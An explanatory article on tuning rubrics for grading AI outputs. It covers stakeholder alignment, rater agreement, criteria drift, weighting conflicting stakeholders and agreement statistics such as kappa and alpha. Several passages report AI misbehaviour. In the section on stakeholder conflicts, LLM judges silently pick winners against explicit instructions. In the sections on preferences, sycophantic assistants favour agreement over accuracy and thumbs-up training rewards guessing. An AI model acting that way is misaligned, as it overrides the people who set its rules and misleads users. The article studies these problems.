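# Tuning evaluation rubrics for AI outputs: matching stakeholders' judgements and getting raters to agree

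## Rubrics, raters and the two aims

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading a piece of work, with descriptions of what earns each score. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to grade the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each criterion may get its own score or count towards one overall judgement. The person or model that applies the rubric is called the rater, and an LLM that does this is called an LLM judge.

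Rubrics matter most where no answer key exists. A computer can check a sum or test whether code works, but no such check will show whether a reply to an annoyed customer was good. Somebody has to write down what "good" means, and raters often interpret the first draft differently. Tuning a rubric means revising its text against data, with two aims. The scores should match the judgements of the stakeholders (the people who commission the AI system, use it or answer for it), and different raters should give the same output the same score.

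### From essays to chatbots

"Rubric" once meant a heading in red ink. In law, for example, it was the title of a statute (Cooper and Gargan, 2009, *Rubrics in Education*). People wanted a common scoring guide well before they called it a rubric. In 1912, a writer named Noyes complained that personal opinion decided how compositions were marked, and asked for a standard that would "mean the same thing to all people in all places". The passage is quoted on the blog of Turnitin, a maker of plagiarism-checking software.

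Half a century later, researchers at the American testing organisation ETS measured how far readers were from agreement. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), they had 53 readers, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen with no shared guide. Nine grades were possible, and 94% of the papers received at least seven of them. The median correlation between readers was .31, where 1 would mean that two readers' grades rose and fell together exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. More than half of the variation was noise or personal taste. The readers still shared a core of common agreement, and five "schools of thought" accounted for most of the systematic differences.

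Suskie (2015), in *An assessment beach read*, lists the five factors as ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. Only mechanics and wording correlated with scores on the writing tests of the day, so those tests measured punctuation and word choice but not whether the writer had anything to say. By 1974 Diederich had turned the factors into a "rating slip" with eight criteria on a five-point scale, giving ideas and organisation double weight. Two years of testing produced descriptions of high, middle and low work for each criterion. Richard Lloyd-Jones called a five-point scoring guide a "rubric" in a 1977 monograph, one of the earliest such uses that Suskie found. According to Corwin Connect's *New Direction in the Development of Rubrics* (2017), interest surged in the 1990s, when schools turned to documenting student achievement against set learning standards. Dawson (2017), in *Assessment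 rubrics*, found people applying the word to anything from teachers' secret scoring sheets to students' own accounts of quality.

AI researchers adopted rubrics from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how rubrics are used in AI. One large use is in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Rubrics also supply rewards in training. A judge scores the model's replies against the criteria, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A fault in the rubric can therefore become a recurring fault in the model's replies. The survey also cites evidence that poor rubrics do active harm by misleading the reward models used in training.

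### A rubric for a returns desk

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The shop's policy allows 30 days to return electronics. Its rubric for evaluating the model's answers has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct policy | 3 | Every statement about returns matches the shop's written policy | Some statement contradicts the policy or invents a rule |
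| Answers the question | 2 | The reply tells the customer whether the return can go ahead | The reply leaves the customer's question open |
| Tone | 1 | The reply is polite and professional | The reply is rude or unprofessional |

A judge may let a false policy through when its rubric asks only for something "helpful, factual, and clear". *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up 60-day return window. A customer might ask, for instance, whether headphones bought six weeks ago can still be returned. A friendly reply could greet the customer warmly and say that the 60-day window leaves plenty of time. A blunt reply could skip the greeting and say no, because electronics have a 30-day limit.

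A human rater reads the customer's message, the reply and the policy, then marks each criterion in the table. An LLM judge gets the same material as text. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source program that sends the judge a separate query for each criterion, so that a good impression on one is less likely to influence the verdict on the next. The judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and explains why in one or two sentences, citing evidence from the reply. The program then adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight (it also allows criteria with negative weights, which subtract a penalty). The friendly reply fails on policy and passes on the rest, so it gets (0 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 0.5. The blunt reply gets 1, or 5/6 from a rater who finds it rude.

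Small choices in this setup can change the result. If the shop's staff leave the policy out of the judge's instructions, the judge can only honestly answer "cannot assess" on "correct policy". Rao and Callison-Burch's benchmark runs normally skip such criteria, and the friendly but wrong reply then scores 3 out of 3. If "cannot assess" counts as zero instead, the reply stays at 3 out of 6.

A small program, the parser, extracts a number from the judge's text. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) ran 13 judges and found that when a judge's answer was badly formatted, the parser fell back to a score of zero on every attribute. A judge that looks harsh may therefore only be formatting its answers badly. The average failure rate was 3.4% on one dataset and 0.6% on another, but it reached 33% for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts.

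### The rubric as a model

*The science of rubric design* (2025), a September post on Snorkel AI's blog, proposes tuning a rubric as one would tune a model. AI developers normally hold the data fixed and adjust the model until its predictions fit. Snorkel AI proposes holding the AI system and its outputs fixed and adjusting the rubric instead. The rubric's wording corresponds to the model's parameters, and the scores raters give under it correspond to the model's predictions.

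In one round, the shop's staff might collect 200 replies and leave the chatbot that wrote them unchanged. A reference panel, whose judgements stand for what the stakeholders want, grades every reply, and the LLM judge scores the same replies under the current rubric. Staff look for replies where the scores and the panel's grades differ, find that the judge keeps passing invented deadlines, and add a line to "correct policy" telling the judge to compare every number of days with the policy. Then the judge scores the same replies again. Since the replies are the same, any change in the scores comes from the new wording, apart from some chance variation between runs of the judge. Staff also keep part of the graded replies out of the loop as a test set. Without one, they could go on adding clauses that each fix two or three known cases but make the judge score replies to next week's mail wrongly.

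Roy and colleagues give the same idea a formula:

M(p, x) = J(p, x; r)

Here p is the prompt (the customer's message), x is the response, J is the judge, r is the rubric and M is the resulting evaluator. The semicolon separates p and x, which vary from case to case, from r, which stays fixed during a round of scoring. With a different rubric, the same J becomes a different evaluator, which may reverse the ranking of the friendly and the blunt reply. A statement such as "we graded the replies with model so-and-so" is therefore incomplete without the rubric.

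Two benchmarks give a sense of how much difference r can make. *RubricBench* (2026) kept the judge models, prompts and settings fixed and varied the rubric: none, one the model wrote for itself, or one people wrote. Judges did persistently worse with self-written rubrics than with human ones, and extra computation when judging did not close the gap. Snorkel AI cites a more dramatic result from MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, where giving an LLM judge a rubric raised its match with human raters from 37.3% to 93.95%. Those rubrics were specific to each test case, though, which makes them close to an answer key, so the shop should expect a smaller gain from using one rubric for all its mail.

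Snorkel AI is a vendor, and its post also advertises its network of experts. The post describes a procedure and argues for it, but its figures come from other groups' studies and it reports no trial of the whole loop. However, Snorkel AI is not the only source for the approach. Chen and colleagues describe a family of methods that treat rubrics as targets for optimisation, most of them from university and industry groups with no stake in Snorkel AI's business.

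Tuning a rubric is only partly like training a model. A training program can calculate which small change to a numerical parameter will reduce the error. Wording can't be adjusted in such small steps, so finding out what an edit does means scoring the outputs again. The formula also includes the judge, J, so a wording that works with one judge may fail with another judge, or with people. Finally, the target can change. Snorkel AI counts it as a benefit that experts may clarify their objective while they argue over the criteria. That is probably true, but the shop's panel may then want to regrade its 200 replies halfway through, whereas labels in ordinary machine learning rarely change.

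### Why neither aim is enough

Stakeholder alignment is how well the scores given under a rubric match the reference panel's judgements, or the outcomes that stakeholders care about. In AI safety, "alignment" refers to the much larger problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, which a well-tuned returns rubric does nothing to solve. Agreement is how consistently raters using the same rubric give an output the same score. Snorkel AI treats stakeholder alignment and agreement as two axes and warns against optimising either alone.

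The tone criterion shows the trouble with vague wording. "Polite and professional" survived the first draft because nobody at the shop would object to it. But one rater finds the blunt reply efficient, another finds it cold, and the text gives them no way to settle it. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a study from Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, classes such criteria as "subjective" because they rest on words like "clear" or "professional" without an example, checklist or decision rule to define them. The researchers found this fault in 52.6% of the human-written rubrics they labelled and in 86.7% of the machine-generated ones. A vague criterion can also fail on stakeholder alignment. Even if it sounds like what the stakeholders want, a judge may fall back on a preference for fluent prose and give scores that differ from theirs.

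If the tone criterion were replaced with "contains a greeting", disagreement would almost disappear, among both people and LLM judges. But the friendly reply, which contains the false deadline, would pass, and the blunt one would fail. If nearly every reply in the shop's mail opens with a greeting, the criterion would give almost all of them the same mark. Qi and colleagues call rubrics "low signal" when they give nearly equal scores to answers of different quality. They applied this label to 21.1% of the human-written rubrics and 40.0% of the machine-generated ones.

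The same thing happens with sensible rubric edits, not just with greetings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model clarify the clauses on which five LLM judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose clearly, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. Measurement theory has long separated these two questions as reliability and validity, and Roy and colleagues make the same distinction ("agreement is not validity") for LLM judges.

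### Agreement among whom

Snorkel AI's account is inconsistent about whose agreement to maximise. Its opening paragraphs refer to agreement among stakeholders, but its summary refers to agreement among evaluators. These can be different people with different reasons to disagree. Suppose the shop's head of sales wants every refusal to come with an apology and a voucher, and its lawyer wants neither. They may read the rubric identically and still want different scores, and rewording it won't help until someone decides what refusals should include. But if two contractors disagree about whether "professional" rules out an exclamation mark, a clearer sentence in the rubric is enough.

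In practice, disagreements often mix the two. Physicians who graded HealthBench conversations agreed with one another only 55% to 75% of the time. The benchmark's creators, quoted by Snorkel AI, list ambiguous criteria and differences in the physicians' tolerance for risk among the possible reasons. It is therefore safer to use "agreement" only for raters who apply the same rubric, to say each time whether they are people or LLM judges, and to treat a conflict among stakeholders as a question about what the rubric should reward.

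Even with the terms sorted out, the two aims are closer relatives than the picture of two axes suggests. To measure stakeholder alignment, Snorkel AI advises picking a small group that can speak for the objectives and applying the same agreement measures to it. Write S for any statistic that compares two sets of scores for the same outputs. The simplest is the share of outputs on which they match, and better ones discount lucky matches. Let H(p, x) be the panel's judgement of a reply. Then:

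- agreement between judges J₁ and J₂ = S(J₁(p, x; r), J₂(p, x; r))
- stakeholder alignment of judge J₁ = S(J₁(p, x; r), H(p, x))

Both aims use the same statistic but different references, so an edit to the rubric r can improve one without improving the other. Agreement compares two judges who both use r, so an edit can raise the figure by moving both to the same wrong judgement, as the greeting criterion does. Stakeholder alignment compares a judge using r with the stakeholders' own judgements, H, which the edit doesn't change.

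That holds only if the panel judges without the rubric. If its members grade with the same rubric as the judges, r enters H too, and the alignment figure becomes one more measure of agreement between raters. A panel that marks "contains a greeting" will match the LLM judge almost perfectly and reveal nothing about what the shop wants. One way to avoid this is to use outcomes, such as a record of which customers had to write in a second time. Another is to ask panel members, before they see the rubric, which of two replies they would rather send.

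## Deciding whose judgement the rubric should match

Before tuning its rubric, the shop has to decide whose judgements go into H, the standard the rubric's scores should match. It could ask a few experienced employees to grade replies, ask people which of two replies they prefer, use the ratings customers leave after a chat, or wait to see which complaints stay resolved. These sources would not all give the same H, so a rubric tuned to one can do badly on another.

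### A small panel of experts

Experts can judge things that users can't, such as whether a dose is safe or a deadline is real. Their criteria also seem worth paying for. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones in RubricBench raised judges' accuracy by about 27%.

Most of the expense is people's time. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes how fourteen clinicians divided the work: two set the scope, seven wrote the criteria, three checked them against medical evidence and two settled disputes. Everyone declared conflicts of interest, and nobody with a direct conflict over a criterion took part in the final ruling on it. The shop could copy this last rule at no extra expense, for instance by having someone other than the team that built the chatbot make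 the final decision on what counts as a correct reply.

An expert panel can represent the views of only a few people. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) uses 184 criteria based mostly on British and American guidance, which may not suit other health systems. One expert labelled each criterion, so nobody can tell whether a second would have disagreed. Experts often disagree on questions of value. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each chose between two options in 50 cases designed to set medical values against each other. In 24 of the cases, neither option got more than 70% support. If doctors in general split 60–40 on a case, a randomly drawn panel of three will favour the less popular option about 35% of the time.

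What experts ask for can also differ from what they do. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians answered 285 medical cases, and other physicians graded the answers against 30 expert-written criteria per case. The average answer met about 10 of the 30. Most of the physicians in this exercise were residents, which may explain part of the gap. But a list of everything a good answer could contain probably also includes more than a working doctor would write. So the shop's panel should grade real replies as well as list what it wants to see.

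### How HealthBench and PaperBench got their standards

HealthBench's creators sought a broad range of judgements, selecting 262 physicians from 1,021 candidates. The physicians wrote roughly ten criteria for each conversation. Each criterion states one expectation and carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), so a reply's strengths on some criteria can offset its faults on others.

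*GAPS* (2025) criticises this design because the physicians set the points without a stated reason for ranking one item above another or a formal link to medical evidence, so different items may follow different personal standards. *GAPS* promotes a rival method that generates criteria from clinical guidelines, but its criticism seems fair. The total number of physicians can also give a false impression of how many judged any one reply. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that exactly two physicians graded the reply in 94.1% of cases, which leaves no majority to follow when they disagree.

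*PaperBench*, which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research, involved each paper's author closely in developing its rubric. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) approached 42 conference-paper authors, and 20 agreed to help. For each paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric and took it through several rounds of internal review. The paper's author then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. Each rubric took multiple weeks from first reading the paper to sign-off, and many tens of hours of labour.

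Each rubric is a tree. It starts with a broad requirement, such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced", and splits it into narrower ones until an expert could check each in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final requirements, and every requirement below the top is weighted relative to the others in its group.

A paper's author is a sensible choice of judge, since published papers leave out details that only the author can supply. But the author's view of which contribution matters most is one person's opinion. Starace and colleagues concede that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". Convenience also partly shaped the pool of authors, because the team had already dropped papers whose authors mostly worked at places that made collaboration unlikely.

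The shop's returns policy, like a PaperBench paper, has an author who can say what it means. For tone, which has no such author, the shop would learn more from a broad group of customers than from several weeks with one manager.

### Preferences, ratings and outcomes

People usually find it easier to choose between two replies than to decide whether one of them deserves 0.6 or 0.7. However, their choices don't show the reasons behind them, and working out the criteria from the choices takes separate work. Preferences also depend on who is asked and how, so the shop can't assume that one group's preferences will match another's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how far people favoured replies that agreed with the user in three sets of pairwise judgements. In votes by real users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, this "agreeability gap" grew from 7.8%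 when the stakes were low to 16.3% when they were high. Among crowdworkers who played the part of users, it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. In the third dataset it stayed between 1% and 2%. Some of this preference is justified, since users are often right.

Customers' ratings come from the people the replies are for, and they cost little to collect once a product is running. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such feedback and user behaviour, such as whether users come back, as the gold standard, but note that prototypes often have too little of this data.

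Users can also give higher ratings to a less accurate assistant, even when it doesn't help them do better work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same assistant, which differed only in their instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test where a user kept pushing for a different answer, this version was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the assistant without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to agree. Yet participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In the half of the study where people used the assistant to improve their emails, the quality of the final emails, as graded by an LLM, did not detectably differ between versions.

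Thumbs-up buttons further distort the record of what users value. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that users often ignore a clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that comes later. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a chat, amid thanks and flattery. At the returns desk, a chatbot that asks "When did you buy the headphones?" could get fewer thumbs-ups than one that guesses.

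A rubric can also be checked against later outcomes instead of people's opinions. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese matchmaking service that sells to parents seeking matches for their adult children. An LLM judge scored 60 conversations by human sales agents on seven criteria, and company records showed which conversations had ended in payment. Two criteria, drawing out the client's needs and pacing the conversation well, correlated with payment at 0.37 and 0.35. Remembering what the client had said earlier had almost no correlation with payment (0.02). The equally weighted total correlated at 0.27, less than either of the two stronger criteria alone. New weights raised this to 0.35, but the team chose them using the same 60 conversations, so the gain may not hold for new ones. With so few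 conversations, the study could also easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2 for memory.

Outcomes take time to appear and are often rare. Only 319 of the service's 59,316 conversations had a verified sale. An earlier pilot with 14 conversations had suggested that higher scores went with worse results, largely because it mixed human agents with AI ones. An outcome also may not measure what it seems to. A sale shows that the company made money, but the parents may not have got what they needed. At the shop, a customer who is told there is "plenty of time" will stop writing, so the complaint will count as resolved until the warehouse sends the headphones back. The shop would do better to count an order as resolved only after the return has gone through or the customer has accepted the refusal.

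### Criteria drift

Whichever of these targets is chosen, the people behind it may not know what they want in advance, and they may change their minds. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that picked out names from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

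Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would have stopped it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce new outputs. Their study was small, with one main task and sessions of about an hour, so it shows that drift happens but not how large it usually is.

Later tools are built on the assumption that drift will happen. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring program that derives criteria from the outputs by looking at what those with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest.

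Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how consistently researchers rate the same idea over time. They had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same idea in both. The reliability of the repeated rating was about 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score again. However, they detected no change in the weight the researchers placed on originality, clarity and the other criteria.

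The team also tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. Ratings of these ideas rose by 0.29 points on a ten-point scale, but the rating of the unchanged idea, which was repeated in both rounds, rose by 0.44 points, so the 0.29-point rise may not mean the new ideas were better. After correction for the unchanged idea's rise, the gain was −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. A modest real improvement is still possible, and the rise for the unchanged idea could itself be due to chance.

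So a rubric that matches the panel 90% of the time in March may match it less often later, as the panel's judgements change. To prepare for this, the panel could look at 20 replies before choosing criteria, as one of Shankar and colleagues' participants suggested. When the panel redefines a criterion, it should regrade the old replies that the change affects, since H will otherwise mix two standards. The shop can also hide a few old replies in each new batch to see whether their grades change. If weights are steadier than scores, the shop can set the weights once and spend its checking time on the scores, but the evidence for this is thin, covering only a few weeks at one university.

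### When stakeholders want different things

Stakeholders can also disagree from the start, even if each one's judgement stays steady. Suppose reply A is accurate but curt, and reply B is charming but vague about the policy. Customers weight accuracy at 0.3 and tone at 0.7, and the shop's compliance staff do the reverse.

| | Accuracy | Tone | Customers' total | Compliance total | Equal weights |
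|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Reply B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Customers prefer B and compliance staff prefer A. Equal weights, which are also the average of the two groups' weights, choose B. Write w for the weight on accuracy, so that tone gets 1 − w. Then A's lead over B is

0.4w − 0.5(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.5

This difference is −0.23 for customers and +0.13 for compliance staff, and it changes sign at w = 5/9, or about 0.56. Equal weights (w = 0.5) give the same ranking as the customers' weights, so reporting only the equal-weight scores, 0.70 to 0.65, overrules the compliance staff without telling readers. If A had scored 0.6 on tone, equal weights would have produced the compliance staff's ranking instead, overruling the customers.

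An LLM judge can make this choice without anyone noticing. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for cases where the judge names a winner although the rubric leaves the trade-off open. They gave six models the exact results for pairs of answers on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The instructions expressly banned deciding by the majority of criteria. Every model handled all the clear cases correctly, but on 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, the models picked winners in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. When a model kept its choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, that choice had followed the banned majority rule in all 577 cases.

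Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements, but that helps only if someone has stated a rule. When the trade-off was left open, GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it gave no trade-off to justify the choice. A shop that gives its judge two criteria without weights is therefore leaving the judge to choose between customers and compliance staff.

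### Negotiated weights and separate scores

The two groups could negotiate weights and write them down. A range is enough for each weight. If they agree on a weight for accuracy between 0.6 and 0.7, A wins across the whole range, by 0.04 to 0.13. If their range includes 5/9, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, and a person judges the pair.

Pan and colleagues tested this kind of rule on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and also named an overall winner. With no agreed weights, the rule could decide 78.0% of the comparisons. Requiring each weight to lie between 0.20 and 0.40 raised this to 80.5%. The rule contradicted the person's overall verdict in 3.9% of the newly decided cases, compared with 0.9% of those it could already decide. People who can't put a number on their priorities can reveal them by choosing between example pairs. In a second dataset,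 MultiPref, four or fewer such choices produced usable weights for 78 of 80 raters, but 15% of the extra decisions these weights made possible went against the rater's own verdict.

The main advantage of negotiated weights is that everyone can see what was agreed. But nobody negotiated in these experiments. The researchers set the range for HUMAINE, and the MultiPref weights came from one rater at a time. Real groups have to bargain, so the more senior side may get the weights it wants. Any set of weights also lets a pleasant enough tone make up for a false statement, unless the weight on tone is very small.

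Reporting separate scores avoids the bargain. The shop would report that B scores 0.78 to A's 0.55 for customers, and 0.62 to A's 0.75 for compliance staff. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues for this kind of openness, saying that evaluators should ask whose values dominate a model's outputs and whose are absent, and aim for balance where legitimate values conflict. Separate scores could also show a developer that a new version of the chatbot pleases customers more and compliance staff less, which a single total would hide. But somebody must still combine the two scores to choose a reply or to give a training program the single reward it needs.

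If the shop wants to know what customers prefer, customers also have to do the marking. Applying a second set of weights to the same marks is not enough, because customers might not agree that reply A deserves 0.4 for tone. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. When Pan and colleagues used a person's own marks to predict which answer that person preferred overall, they predicted the wrong answer in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The error rose to 28.8% when they used the average marks of the other three people. It was about as high with a single other person's marks, so averaging was not the cause.

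### Hard requirements and the spread of opinion

Some failings should not be offset by strengths elsewhere. If compliance staff require an accuracy score of at least 0.8, then B fails with 0.5, regardless of its charm. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted this distinction between criteria that may sometimes fail and those that "must absolutely pass". By setting a hard requirement in this example, the shop overrules its customers, but it does so openly and can explain why.

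The danger of a veto is false alarms. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested LLM judges on whether texts in 14 languages were acceptable, using a rubric with a "one-vote veto". Under this rubric, GPT-5.2 became 58 percentage points better at catching unacceptable texts than at clearing acceptable ones. Qwen-3.5-Plus became more balanced, so the effect depends on the judge. False alarms also become more common as vetoes are added. If each of five requirements wrongly fails a good reply 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 23% of good replies will fail.

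A minimum total score can't replace a veto. Zheng and colleagues give no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 of their 30 criteria, but all the criteria count equally, so an answer can reach the minimum without including a vital safety warning. Pan and colleagues tried a milder safeguard on HUMAINE, letting the weight on safety go as high as 0.55. Their rule then picked no winner in any of the 238 cases where an answer led on the other three criteria but lost on safety. People could judge those cases instead.

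The shop could also keep the whole spread of judgements and record, say, that 60% of the panel preferred B. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a similar aim for language models, called "distributional pluralism", where a model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a target population. Keeping the spread can change which LLM judge a team picks. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the judge chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for items where several ratings can be correct. The spread can also help a team interpret the text being rated. *When Models Disagree* (2026) had models sort public comments about food policy by theme, and treated comments that split the votes three or four ways as making several arguments at once.

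Measuring a spread takes many raters, however. With two raters, the usual number in HealthBench, the only possible results are agreement or a tie. Even with 25 raters, a 70% share has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The spread also depends on who is on the panel. A panel of 90 customers and 10 compliance staff will favour B almost whatever the compliance staff think. And a 60–40 split looks the same whether it comes from different values or from careless grading.

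For the returns desk, a hard requirement makes the most sense for statements about the policy, because the policy is written down and customers lose money when the chatbot gets it wrong. The shop should test that requirement for false alarms before relying on it. Tone and helpfulness can have a negotiated range of weights, with customers and staff each marking a sample of replies themselves. When the better of two replies depends on which weights in the range are used, the decision should go to a named person with the authority to choose between the two groups.

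## Measuring agreement between raters

To tune its rubric, the shop must choose a statistic S for comparing two sets of scores. Percentage agreement (or raw agreement), the share of replies on which the scores match, is easy to understand. But it counts matches that happen by chance, so two contractors who marked replies pass or fail by tossing coins would have about 50% agreement.

### Labels such as pass and fail

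Cohen's kappa (κ), published by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960, corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding up the products gives pₑ. If one rater passes 55% of replies and the other passes 50%, they would both pass 27.5% by chance and both fail 22.5%, so pₑ = 0.50. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

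κ suits two raters and labels that have no order. Fleiss' κ extends the idea to more raters. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, plain κ counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, and near misses are common on such scales. Rao and Callison-Burch ran an LLM judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known scores. On the four criteria with ordered levels, the judge gave exactly the right score only 38% to 58% of the time, but it was within one step 85% to 93% of the time.

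### Scores on a scale

Weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses. *PrivDev* (2026) sets out the common quadratic version, in which the credit for scores s and t is

w = 1 − ((s − t) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score))²

On a five-point scale, scores one step apart receive a credit of 0.94, scores two steps apart receive 0.75, and scores four steps apart receive 0. The formula for κ stays the same, except that pₒ is now the average credit observed and pₑ is the average credit expected by chance.

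Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same reply, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. The user chooses how to measure disagreement, for instance 0 for matching labels and 1 for different ones, or the squared difference for numbers. α works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits a shop whose contractors each score only some of the replies. On pass/fail marks, it is nearly the same as Fleiss' κ. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) calculate in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that the two differ by about 0.001 with three judges, 100 replies and a Fleiss' κ of 0.6.

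The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores and two or more raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(noise))

Each V is a variance. V(raters) is large when some raters are consistently harsher than others. A second version, the ICC for consistency, drops V(raters) from the formula, so these differences in harshness no longer lower the result. Both versions fall when the replies are all about equally good, because V(replies) is then small.

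Kendall's tau (τ) is a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two raters place the replies. Take every possible pair of replies. C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders:

τ = (C − D) / number of pairs

A variant called τ-b adjusts for ties. Spearman's correlation is another measure of this type.

The choice matters most when one rater is consistently harsher than another. For example, one rater might score four replies 5, 4, 3 and 2 for tone, while a second scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

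| Statistic | Kind of score | Raters | What it misses | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any fixed set of options | Two, or averaged over pairs | Lucky matches, size of disagreements | 0% |
| Cohen's κ | Unordered labels | Two | Size of disagreements | −0.23 |
| Weighted κ (quadratic) | Ordered levels | Two | Whether a low value comes from harshness or from noise | 0.71 |
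| Krippendorff's α (squared differences) | Numbers (other kinds with other distances) | Two or more | Which rater is out of line | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Numbers | Two or more | Which rater is out of line | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | Numbers | Two or more | Uniform harshness | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ | Anything with an order | Two | Uniform harshness, size of gaps | 1.00 |

The τ of 1 is the relevant figure if the shop only wants to know which reply is best. But if the shop sends every reply that scores at least 3, it would send three replies based on the first rater's scores and only two based on the second's. τ does not reflect this disagreement, which affects customers.

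Comparing an agreement coefficient such as α with a rank correlation can show why raters disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used three LLM judges to score 200 outputs on each of its measures. Agreement was poor on some measures, with an α of 0.42 on one. The rank correlations were almost as low as the α values. Differences in strictness alone would have left the rankings the same, so the judges also disagreed about which outputs were better.

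### The prevalence problem

Suppose raters A and B mark "correct policy" on two batches of 100 replies.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 45 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Table 2 | 83 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 0.13 |

In table 1, A passes 55 replies and B passes 50. As worked out above, pₑ is 0.50, so

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

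In table 2, A passes 93 and B passes 88. Chance alone would produce a lot of agreement:

pₑ = 0.93 × 0.88 + 0.07 × 0.12 = 0.827

κ = (0.85 − 0.827) / (1 − 0.827) = 0.13

The raters disagreed on 15 replies in each batch. The only difference is that nearly all the replies in the second batch are good, which leaves little room between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described it in 1990, and also noted that κ can rise when the raters' pass rates are further apart. In table 2, κ would have risen to 0.18 if A had been the more lenient rater on all 15 disputed replies.

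Switching to α doesn't help, since it is also 0.13 for table 2. Weighting doesn't help either. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated the form of legal summaries. Their scores were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted κ was −0.11 because most scores had the same value.

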